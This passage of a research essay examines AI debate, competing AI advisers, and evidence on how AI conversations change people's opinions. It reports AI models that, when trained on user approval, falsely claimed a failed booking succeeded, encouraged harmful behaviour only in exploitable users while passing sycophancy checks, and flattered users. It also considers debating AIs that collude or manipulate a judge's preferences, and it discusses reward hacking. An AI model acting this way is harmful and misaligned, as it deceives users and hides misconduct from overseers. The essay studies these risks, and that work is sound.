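In the 2018 paper's experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest AI and a lying AI took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9 percent of the time if the lying one had to name its false digit at the start, and 74.4 percent if the lying one could change its answer during the game.

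Later experiments mostly use language models, and often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) describe the results as mixed in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Khan and colleagues (2024) let AI debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and judges became more accurate when the researchers optimised the debaters for persuasiveness. This was encouraging because persuasive skill might have helped debaters arguing for wrong answers just as much. But those arguing for right answers could point to evidence in the text. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that, without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

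*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate and consultancy on disputed factual claims and found debate more accurate with all five types of judge. The human judges were right 70.1 percent of the time. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) also found that debate beat consultancy on image questions on which the AI models disagreed.

Debate seems to help mainly by making judges less likely to accept wrong answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate did better than consultancy for three of five model pairings and made no difference for the other two. In those three, judges endorsed wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the criticism instead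 of just summarising it.

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct a judge who starts out wrong. They recruited 507 people across five experiments and balanced each experiment so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. In the basic debate condition, people chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

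| Human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three debate results are statistically significant improvements. But 57.6 percent accuracy is still poor for a judge whose decisions might be used to train an AI, since a coin toss would be right half the time.

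AI judges gained less from debate, which raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Carro and colleagues also had panels of seven AI judges discuss each debate. When the judges were all copies of one model, those in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5 percent of the time and a wrong one only 8.6 percent of the time. With a mixture of models, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 percent. Copies of one model are therefore poor at correcting each other's mistakes, at least in this setting.

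Researchers have also begun to train models by debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one AI proposes a solution, a second criticises it, the first replies, and an AI judge decides. Carro and colleagues describe this work as the first evidence that such training reduces reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. They also cite a 2026 experiment in which debaters improved at mathematical reasoning but learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

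### When the question is what the judge wants

The accuracy figures above all come from questions whose answers the debate couldn't change, just as nothing the AIs say can change the number of primes below 1,000. But a debate about what the judge wants may change what the judge wants, and with it the correct answer.

Suppose the traveller would rate a holiday in Bali at 0.8 and one in Alaska at 0.6. The AI arguing for Alaska could tell her something true about her passport, or it could show her photographs of glaciers until she rates Alaska at 0.9. She would then declare that AI the winner, and by her new preferences she would be right. Making it hard to lie doesn't prevent this, because the AI can change her preferences without lying.

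The AI arguing for Bali can object that she didn't care about glaciers an hour ago. This is easy to check if she wrote down her ratings before the debate. But those ratings don't show whether the photographs informed her or manipulated her. The AI might also find that showing her beach photographs wins more often than objecting.

The judge could agree to use only the ratings she wrote down beforehand, much as the experimenters held the lying AI to its first digit. This would make the glacier photographs useless, but it would also rule out good arguments such as the one about octopuses.

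Irving and colleagues worried that arguments might not move people away from moral views that were wrong to begin with. They thought someone could easily doubt that debate would work here while trusting it to distinguish a cat from a dog. Manipulation raises the opposite concern, that people are too easily swayed.

Debate also opposes the AIs' interests only over who wins. Suppose winning is worth 1 to each AI, and each also gains 5 if the judge comes to love paperclips. One AI includes an advertisement in its argument that would make the judge love them. Exposing the advertisement would gain the other AI at most 1, by turning a certain loss into a certain win, and would lose it the 5, so it says nothing. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both AIs for honesty and rejected the idea partly because the AIs could then collude, but a shared interest outside the game also makes collusion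 possible.

### Competition between advisers with different goals

Commercial AI advisers usually have goals that depend on what people do after the conversation. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask when competition between such advisers would serve a user as well as one perfectly aligned AI, even if each adviser has its own goals.

The model is a Stackelberg game, in which some players commit to a strategy and another player sees it before responding. Each AI company first commits to a rule for how its AI will converse, for example by training a model and releasing it. The user learns these rules and decides how to question the AIs. She then faces a particular case about which the AIs know things she doesn't. After talking to them, she takes the action with the highest expected utility according to her updated beliefs. The companies' payoffs depend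 on her action and on the state of the world.

The main condition is that some weighted mixture of the companies' utility functions comes close to the user's:

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Here u(a, y) is the user's utility if she takes action a in state y, and Uᵢ is company i's. The weights wᵢ are nonnegative and add up to 1, c is a constant, and the inequality must hold for every action and state. Geometrically, the user's utility function, shifted by a constant, lies within ε of the convex hull of the companies' functions, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

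Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AIs owned by drug companies. Each AI favours good treatments but also its owner's drugs. A sale for one company is a lost sale for another, so these biases cancel out when the AIs' preferences are averaged, and the average matches what the doctor wants.

Under this condition, the user's expected utility in any equilibrium is at most 2ε below what she would get from a perfectly aligned AI. The simplest version of this result also assumes that an aligned AI could tell her which action is best. In another version, which doesn't need that assumption, she tests all the AIs and then uses only the one that serves her best.

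The proof uses the fact that any company could switch to the rule that an aligned AI would use. The user would then do at least as well as with an aligned AI. In equilibrium, no company gains by switching, so the weighted average of their payoffs wouldn't rise either. That average is within ε of the user's utility both before and after the switch. Her utility therefore can't rise by more than 2ε, which means she was already doing nearly as well as she could.

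A courtroom example shows that the companies have to take each other into account. A judge thinks the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. She gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets the same payoff as the judge if she convicts and nothing if she acquits, while the defence lawyer gets the same payoff as the judge only if she acquits, and otherwise nothing. The lawyers' payoffs therefore add up to the judge's.

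If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer calls every innocent defendant innocent, and half of the guilty ones too. The judge is then only just willing to acquit everyone called innocent, and her average payoff is 5/3. The prosecutor's payoff is only 2/3, because half of the guilty go free. If the prosecutor revealed the truth, the prosecutor's payoff would double to 4/3 and the judge's would rise to 2.

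### Advisers who lean the same way

Whether the condition holds depends on how the advisers' biases are arranged. Suppose three companies advise the traveller, and each company's utility has the form:

U = E + pH + rF

E is how much she would enjoy the trip, H is the price of the hotel and F is the length of the flight, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The numbers p and r describe the company's bias. The traveller cares only about E, so her own position is (0, 0). (The companies and all the numbers are invented.)

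| Company | (p, r) in a balanced market | (p, r) in a one-sided market |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel chain | (0.6, 0) | (0.6, 0) |
| Airline | (−0.3, 0.6) | (0.3, 0.6) |
| Railway | (−0.3, −0.6) | (0.3, −0.6) |

In the balanced market, the three positions average to (0, 0), so ε is 0. In the one-sided market, hotels pay all three companies a commission, and every mixture has a p of at least 0.3. The closest mixture gives the airline and the railway half the weight each, which leaves a bias of 0.3H. Setting c to −0.15 splits this error evenly, so ε is 0.15 and the traveller can lose up to 0.3 under the guarantee.

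Suppose she is choosing between an expensive hotel, where her enjoyment would be 0.7, and a cheap one, where it is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3. The flight is the same for both. Without advice, she chooses the expensive hotel because she expects only 0.6 from the cheap one. If she knew in advance how much she would enjoy the cheap hotel, she would average 0.8.

In the balanced market, the airline wants her to know when the cheap hotel is good, because the cheap hotel is then worth 0.9 to the airline and the expensive one is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. In the one-sided market, the expensive hotel is worth 1.3 to the hotel chain and 1.0 to the other two companies, so all three prefer it even when the cheap one is good. None of them mentions the cheap hotel, and none would gain by being the first to do so. Adding a fourth company with the same bias wouldn't help, as with the two apps that both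 promote paperclips.

Collina and colleagues suggest that biases might cancel by chance. If each developer aims at the user's utility and misses at random, the average of k AIs will probably be within ε of it once:

k > ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

N is the number of combinations of action and state, and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. For 100 combinations, an ε of 0.1 and a 5 percent chance of failure, this requires 415 AIs. The calculation also assumes that their errors are independent and average to zero. If all 415 share a bias, perhaps because they learned from similar data, the bias will remain in the average.

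The researchers tested whether mixtures of AIs come closer to a person's views than single AIs do. In one experiment, they rewrote a prompt for rating films in 100 ways and compared the AI's ratings with the average human rating of each film. The best weighted mixture had about 75 percent less squared error than the best single version, so its typical error was about half as large. For moral judgments, the reduction in squared error was about 52 percent, but the same AI with the original prompt stood in for the human. The best weighted mixture of answers from nine language models also matched real people's answers to opinion surveys better than the best single model did.

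These tests measured average error, while the theorem requires a limit on the error for every action and state, or at least for those that could arise in equilibrium. In the film experiment, the plain average of the 100 versions did worse than the best single one, which suggests that the versions shared a bias that only carefully chosen weights could reduce. The researchers also computed equilibria for small games with up to six AIs. The user never did worse than the theorem predicts, and adding a second AI usually helped her considerably.

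### What economists assume about the listener

This work extends economic research on Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. In their model, an informed sender commits to a rule for what to reveal, and a receiver updates their beliefs rationally. Gentzkow and Kamenica later added competing senders and showed that full disclosure is an equilibrium when it is possible, because if two senders reveal everything, neither can hide anything by changing its own rule. So redundancy can protect the truth, just as it can protect manipulation, because in both cases changing one AI's behaviour makes no difference.

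In 1986, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied a related case in which interested parties can withhold facts but can't lie. A sophisticated buyer who knows what a seller could reveal will assume that anything withheld is unfavorable, so even a single seller discloses everything. An unsophisticated buyer needs competition between sellers, which is reliable only if their interests are opposed enough that at least one of them wants to reveal each relevant fact.

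Collina and colleagues also assume a sophisticated user who understands how each AI behaves, draws the correct conclusions from what it says, and acts on them. In one version of their model, she may choose imperfectly, but she still forms accurate beliefs. They acknowledge that the model is highly stylised and that equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler games.

### When the listener averages what they hear

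Wu, Zhu and colleagues, in *The Battling Influencers Game*, study a listener who doesn't reason about motives at all. The listener ends up at a weighted sum of everyone's messages:

x̂ = w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is influencer i's message and wᵢ is how much it counts. The term x₀ is a background influence that no influencer controls, which could be the listener's own starting view. Each influencer wants x̂ to be as close as possible to its target.

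Suppose messages can range from 0 to 6 and a listener adopts the average of two. One influencer wants the listener at 2 and the other at 5. If both send their true targets, the listener ends up at 3.5. The first can pull the listener closer to 2 by sending a lower number, and the second then responds with a higher one. They keep exaggerating until they send 0 and 6, which leaves the listener at 3. Any two targets on opposite sides of 3 would give the same result.

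Wu and colleagues prove that if all the targets differ, then in every pure equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises) all but at most one of the influencers send the most extreme message allowed. If there is an exception, the listener ends up exactly at that influencer's target. For example, if two influencers have targets of 1 and 2, they send messages of 0 and 4, and the listener ends up at 2, so the second influencer gets its target but has still exaggerated.

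The theorem has different consequences for an assistant that wants to know what the listener originally thought. Suppose the listener's original view, x₀, has a weight of 0.2 and each influencer has a weight of 0.4. If the influencers' targets are 1 and 5, their messages are 0 and 6, and the listener ends up at 0.2x₀ + 2.4. An assistant that knows the weights can calculate x₀ from this final view. But if the targets are 1 and 2, the second influencer adjusts its message to offset the listener's original view, so every listener ends up at 2. The assistant then can't infer the original view from the final one, but it can still infer it from the second influencer's message, which is 5 for a listener who started at 0 and 2 for one who started at 6. Ward's clue about how many advertisements a manipulator needs works in the same way.

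Exaggeration can also affect the data that AIs learn from. Wu and colleagues simulated two people who each labelled 10,000 pairs of responses for a shared AI, which used the labels to estimate a single ideal point. The first person's true ideal was −0.1 and the second's was 0.3, but each could pretend to have any ideal from −1 to 1. With honest labels, the AI's estimate was 0.103. The first person then pretended to have an ideal of −0.536, which moved the estimate almost exactly to −0.1. After two more rounds, the two people were pretending to have ideals of −1 and 1, and the estimate was 0.024. This was fairly close to the honest result only because the two exaggerations largely cancelled. An AI that learned about either person from their labels alone would badly misjudge that person's ideal.

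### Changing beliefs and changing preferences

These models differ in what they let an adviser change, which limits what each can show about manipulation.

| Model | What advisers can change | What they can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Debate about a fact | The judge's beliefs | The correct answer |
| Competing persuaders in economics | The listener's beliefs | The listener's utility |
| Collina and colleagues | The user's beliefs | The user's utility |
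| Battling influencers | The listener's final position | The weights and the background influence |

Only the last model could describe a change in what someone wants, since a position can represent a taste as well as an opinion. But its listener has no utility function, so we can't use the model to determine whether the influence left them better or worse off.

The guarantee for competing advisers is especially easy to misread. Suppose that in the balanced market, the hotel chain can show the traveller an advertisement that makes her love expensive hotels. Her position moves from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0), which is still a mixture of the three companies' positions, so ε remains 0 and the theorem applies. The airline tells her truthfully that the cheap hotel is good. She now values the expensive one at 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 and the cheap one at 0.9, so she takes the expensive one and loses 0.2 by her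 original preferences. Competition gave her accurate information about the hotels but did not stop the hotel chain from changing what she wanted.

Testing the AIs before choosing one wouldn't protect her either if she judged them by her altered tastes.

The airline does have a reason to respond, because it wants her to stay in a cheap hotel. It could explain how the advertisement influenced her, but this might not change how she feels about expensive hotels. If showing her its own advertisement for cheap hotels would work better, it will do that instead. Her tastes would then depend partly on which company could afford more advertising, even though each was trying to undo the other's influence.

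## How far AI systems move people, and whether they push the same way

The examples so far have assumed that AIs can change what a person wants, that the change lasts, and that several AIs may push in the same direction. Experiments show that a short conversation with an AI can change people's opinions, but most of the change fades within months, and few studies measure preferences. Different developers' models resemble each other in some respects, but it is much less clear whether they influence the same person in the same way.

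### Conversations that change opinions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a partner trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

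The AI models raised agreement by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, and professional canvassers by 6.9. The debaters then spent eight hours studying the AI that had outperformed them, but did not improve significantly. Of the people who had opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human persuader.

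The AI models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per message and the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent. People could hardly tell when a partner was giving them false information. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had already found, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants.

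An AI can change people's beliefs without aiming to persuade them. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that gave people relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, reduced their belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points, about as much as an AI instructed to persuade them. Only an AI that had to persuade without evidence did clearly worse. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. The size of a change is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone was manipulating the person. Much of what these experiments measure may be closer to informing people, as when an AI tells the driver how long the coast road takes, than to manipulating them, as when it shows her a paperclip advertisement, although some of the claims were false.

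### What remains months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the people from the debater and canvasser experiments again, and 2,782 of them rated the same policies 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance. In their 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

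Those are changes in stated attitudes. The fourth experiment comparing AI with human persuaders measured behaviour by giving people a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control conversation, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When the same people received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

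Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, studied 14,779 people and found that AI increased petition signing by 19.7 percentage points. They found no evidence that AI's effects on attitudes were correlated with its effects on behaviour. By contrast, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that neither AI nor human advice changed behaviour when participants had money at stake. Two assistants could therefore reach different conclusions about the same conversation if one learns from what people say and the other from what they do.

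Two studies come closer to measuring values. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that short discussions made people judge wrongdoing in written scenarios more leniently or more harshly, depending on what the chatbot argued. The shift lasted at least two weeks and, if anything, grew. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 people and found a moderate increase in humility that had not faded after 14 days. But two weeks is short, given how much of the effect on policy opinions disappeared over several months.

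Researchers pay less attention to preferences in the ordinary sense. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. In the laboratory experiments they made that choice immediately, so the shift may have been brief. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures behaviour separately, but its definition of belief change includes changes in preference. That kind of measure can't distinguish an app that corrects the driver's estimate of the travel time from one that changes how much she likes the sea.

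### What this implies for the conversion chance

The 48 percent figure is slightly above the 44 percent success rate at which a second manipulator defeats the averaging rule. But it comes from a deliberate attempt to change one policy opinion, which was measured minutes later, and some opponents might have crossed the midpoint anyway. If those conversions faded as much as the average effect did, the figure would fall to about 7 percent. Defeating the rule would then take about nine such persuaders, all pushing the same way and succeeding independently.

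The conversion chance q differs because it concerns lasting changes from ordinary actions drawn at random. No experiment described here estimates it, and doing so would be difficult. If N people each have one ordinary conversation and nobody converts, q could still be as high as about 3/N at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With 76,977 people, the number in the 2025 experiments, that is about one in 26,000. Confirming the limit of one in 700,000 for someone who sees five years of advertisements would take about 2.1 million trials without a conversion.

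### Training models on users' approval

A developer can also produce a manipulative model by accident. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues took language models that had already been through safety training and trained them to earn approval from simulated users. Within a few rounds, a model learned to encourage drug use when a user wanted encouragement, and to claim that it had booked a ticket when the booking system had failed.

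The researchers then tested a therapy setting in which only 2 percent of the users were easy to exploit. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, showed no change. Adding safety examples to the training data barely helped. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and began talking users out of their trips.

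Because the users were simulated, this is evidence of what such training can reward, not of how often it harms real people. Williams and colleagues point to a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human ratings learned to mislead real evaluators in lower-stakes tasks. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) has since reported similar targeting when the model can see what type of user it is dealing with. When it can't, it becomes more willing to endorse every user's behaviour. Companies have had milder problems of this kind in public. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for models optimised for users' well-being, notes that OpenAI withdrew updates that had made its models too flattering.

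Because of targeting, a single value of q for the whole population can be misleading. Suppose a model manipulates exploitable users successfully in 80 percent of conversations and leaves everyone else alone. If 2 percent of users are exploitable, the average q is 1.6 percent, low enough that the averaging rule could work even with ten AIs. But q is 80 percent for an exploitable user, so the rule fails for them even with one AI.

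Training on approval could also make several companies' models push one person in the same direction without any coordination. If a user hopes to hear that quitting their job is a good idea, such training rewards each model for saying so. Users who hope for different answers would get different advice, so comparing the models' average opinions wouldn't reveal the problem.

### How alike different developers' models are

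In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor involving time. They reported that the answers formed two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues reexamined answers that Jiang's team had collected from 43 models. They found rivers in 90.2 percent of those answers and weaving in 3.3 percent. Among answers from 15 newer models, 80.5 percent used rivers.

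Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested in a follow-up to the original study. The follow-up also criticised the measure of similarity, because 20 to 32 percent of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas still counted as convergent. The original study's pairs passed the same threshold two to three times as often, so this flaw doesn't explain all of the similarity. But nobody had asked people for metaphors under the same conditions, and people might often say "river" too.

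Models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, and that this is more common among more accurate models. In a small exploratory comparison, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found 6 of 46 difficult science questions that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got wrong. Shared errors weaken the case for expecting competing advisers' biases to cancel by chance, because Collina and colleagues' calculation assumed independent errors.

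The evidence on political and moral opinions is more mixed. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites one study that placed 96.3 percent of models in the libertarian-left quadrant of a political test, and other work finding that Chinese models favour centralised government while Western ones favour liberal democracy. The paper also suggests that a model's apparent bias depends on the questionnaire. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), all the models supported free speech and opposed teaching gender theory to elementary school pupils, but they differed on other topics. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the weight models give to values such as care, loyalty and authority differs systematically between developers.

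AI models' shared tendency to push people the same way is not manipulation if nobody chose it for its effect on people. The models may have learned it from similar text. It can still hide a person's original preferences as manipulation would, because resampling one model's answers leaves the others pushing as before. Resampling every model's answers from its own policy may not remove the tendency either, just as asking 15 models for new metaphors would mostly produce more river metaphors. To remove it, the assistant would have to imagine models with different tendencies, and someone would have to choose those tendencies.

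Similarity also affects how many accidental conversions a joint redraw produces. In the earlier example of two apps running one model, the converted share was 51 percent with separate draws and 30 percent with one draw for both. Between those extremes, if ρ is the correlation between the two apps' conversions, the share is:

0.51 − 0.21ρ

The averaging rule chooses paperclips when ρ is below about 0.31 and rejects them when it is higher. None of these similarity studies measures ρ. How similarly two models write does not determine how similarly they affect a person.

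### People advised by several AIs

Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had about 94 people discuss two social issues with one, three or five chatbots, all running on GPT-4. The arguments were the same in each condition, and only the number of chatbots differed. When the chatbots disagreed with participants, three chatbots moved them 0.51 points towards the chatbots' view on a six-point scale, while a single chatbot moved them 0.16 points away from it. Five had no more effect than three, although people reported more pressure to agree with five than with one. The study was small, and one of its two topics showed no difference in opinion change. Still, it suggests that repetition alone can persuade people, in which case a hundred copies of a model could have more influence than one.

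Whether AI advisers agree also affects how far they move people. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked people to predict a stranger's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether someone on a speed date would want to meet again. Participants made a first guess, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and could then change their answer. The table gives results for panels of three AIs.

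| Task | Switched to the majority answer, AIs unanimous | Same, AIs split 2–1 | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority, AIs unanimous | Same, AIs split 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Speed dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

One dissenting AI made people much more likely to stand by a correct answer. The AIs were simple decision trees with explanations worded by GPT-4o. The researchers also didn't choose when the AIs would agree, so the unanimous cases may have differed in other ways.

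An AI that raises objections can also help the persuader by giving in. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), 480 people each talked with two AIs, one arguing for doing something and the other objecting. When the second AI gave in, people tended to be persuaded too. A rival that objects and then concedes may therefore protect a person less than the models of debate and competition suggest.

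The formula for accidental conversions treats each AI as a separate chance to convert the person. Song and colleagues' results don't fit this well, since going from one chatbot to three made a difference but going from three to five did not. But their study measured opinions within a single session, and all the chatbots ran on the same model. The equivalent for a joint counterfactual would be to study people who use several companies' assistants for months, which none of these experiments comes close to doing.
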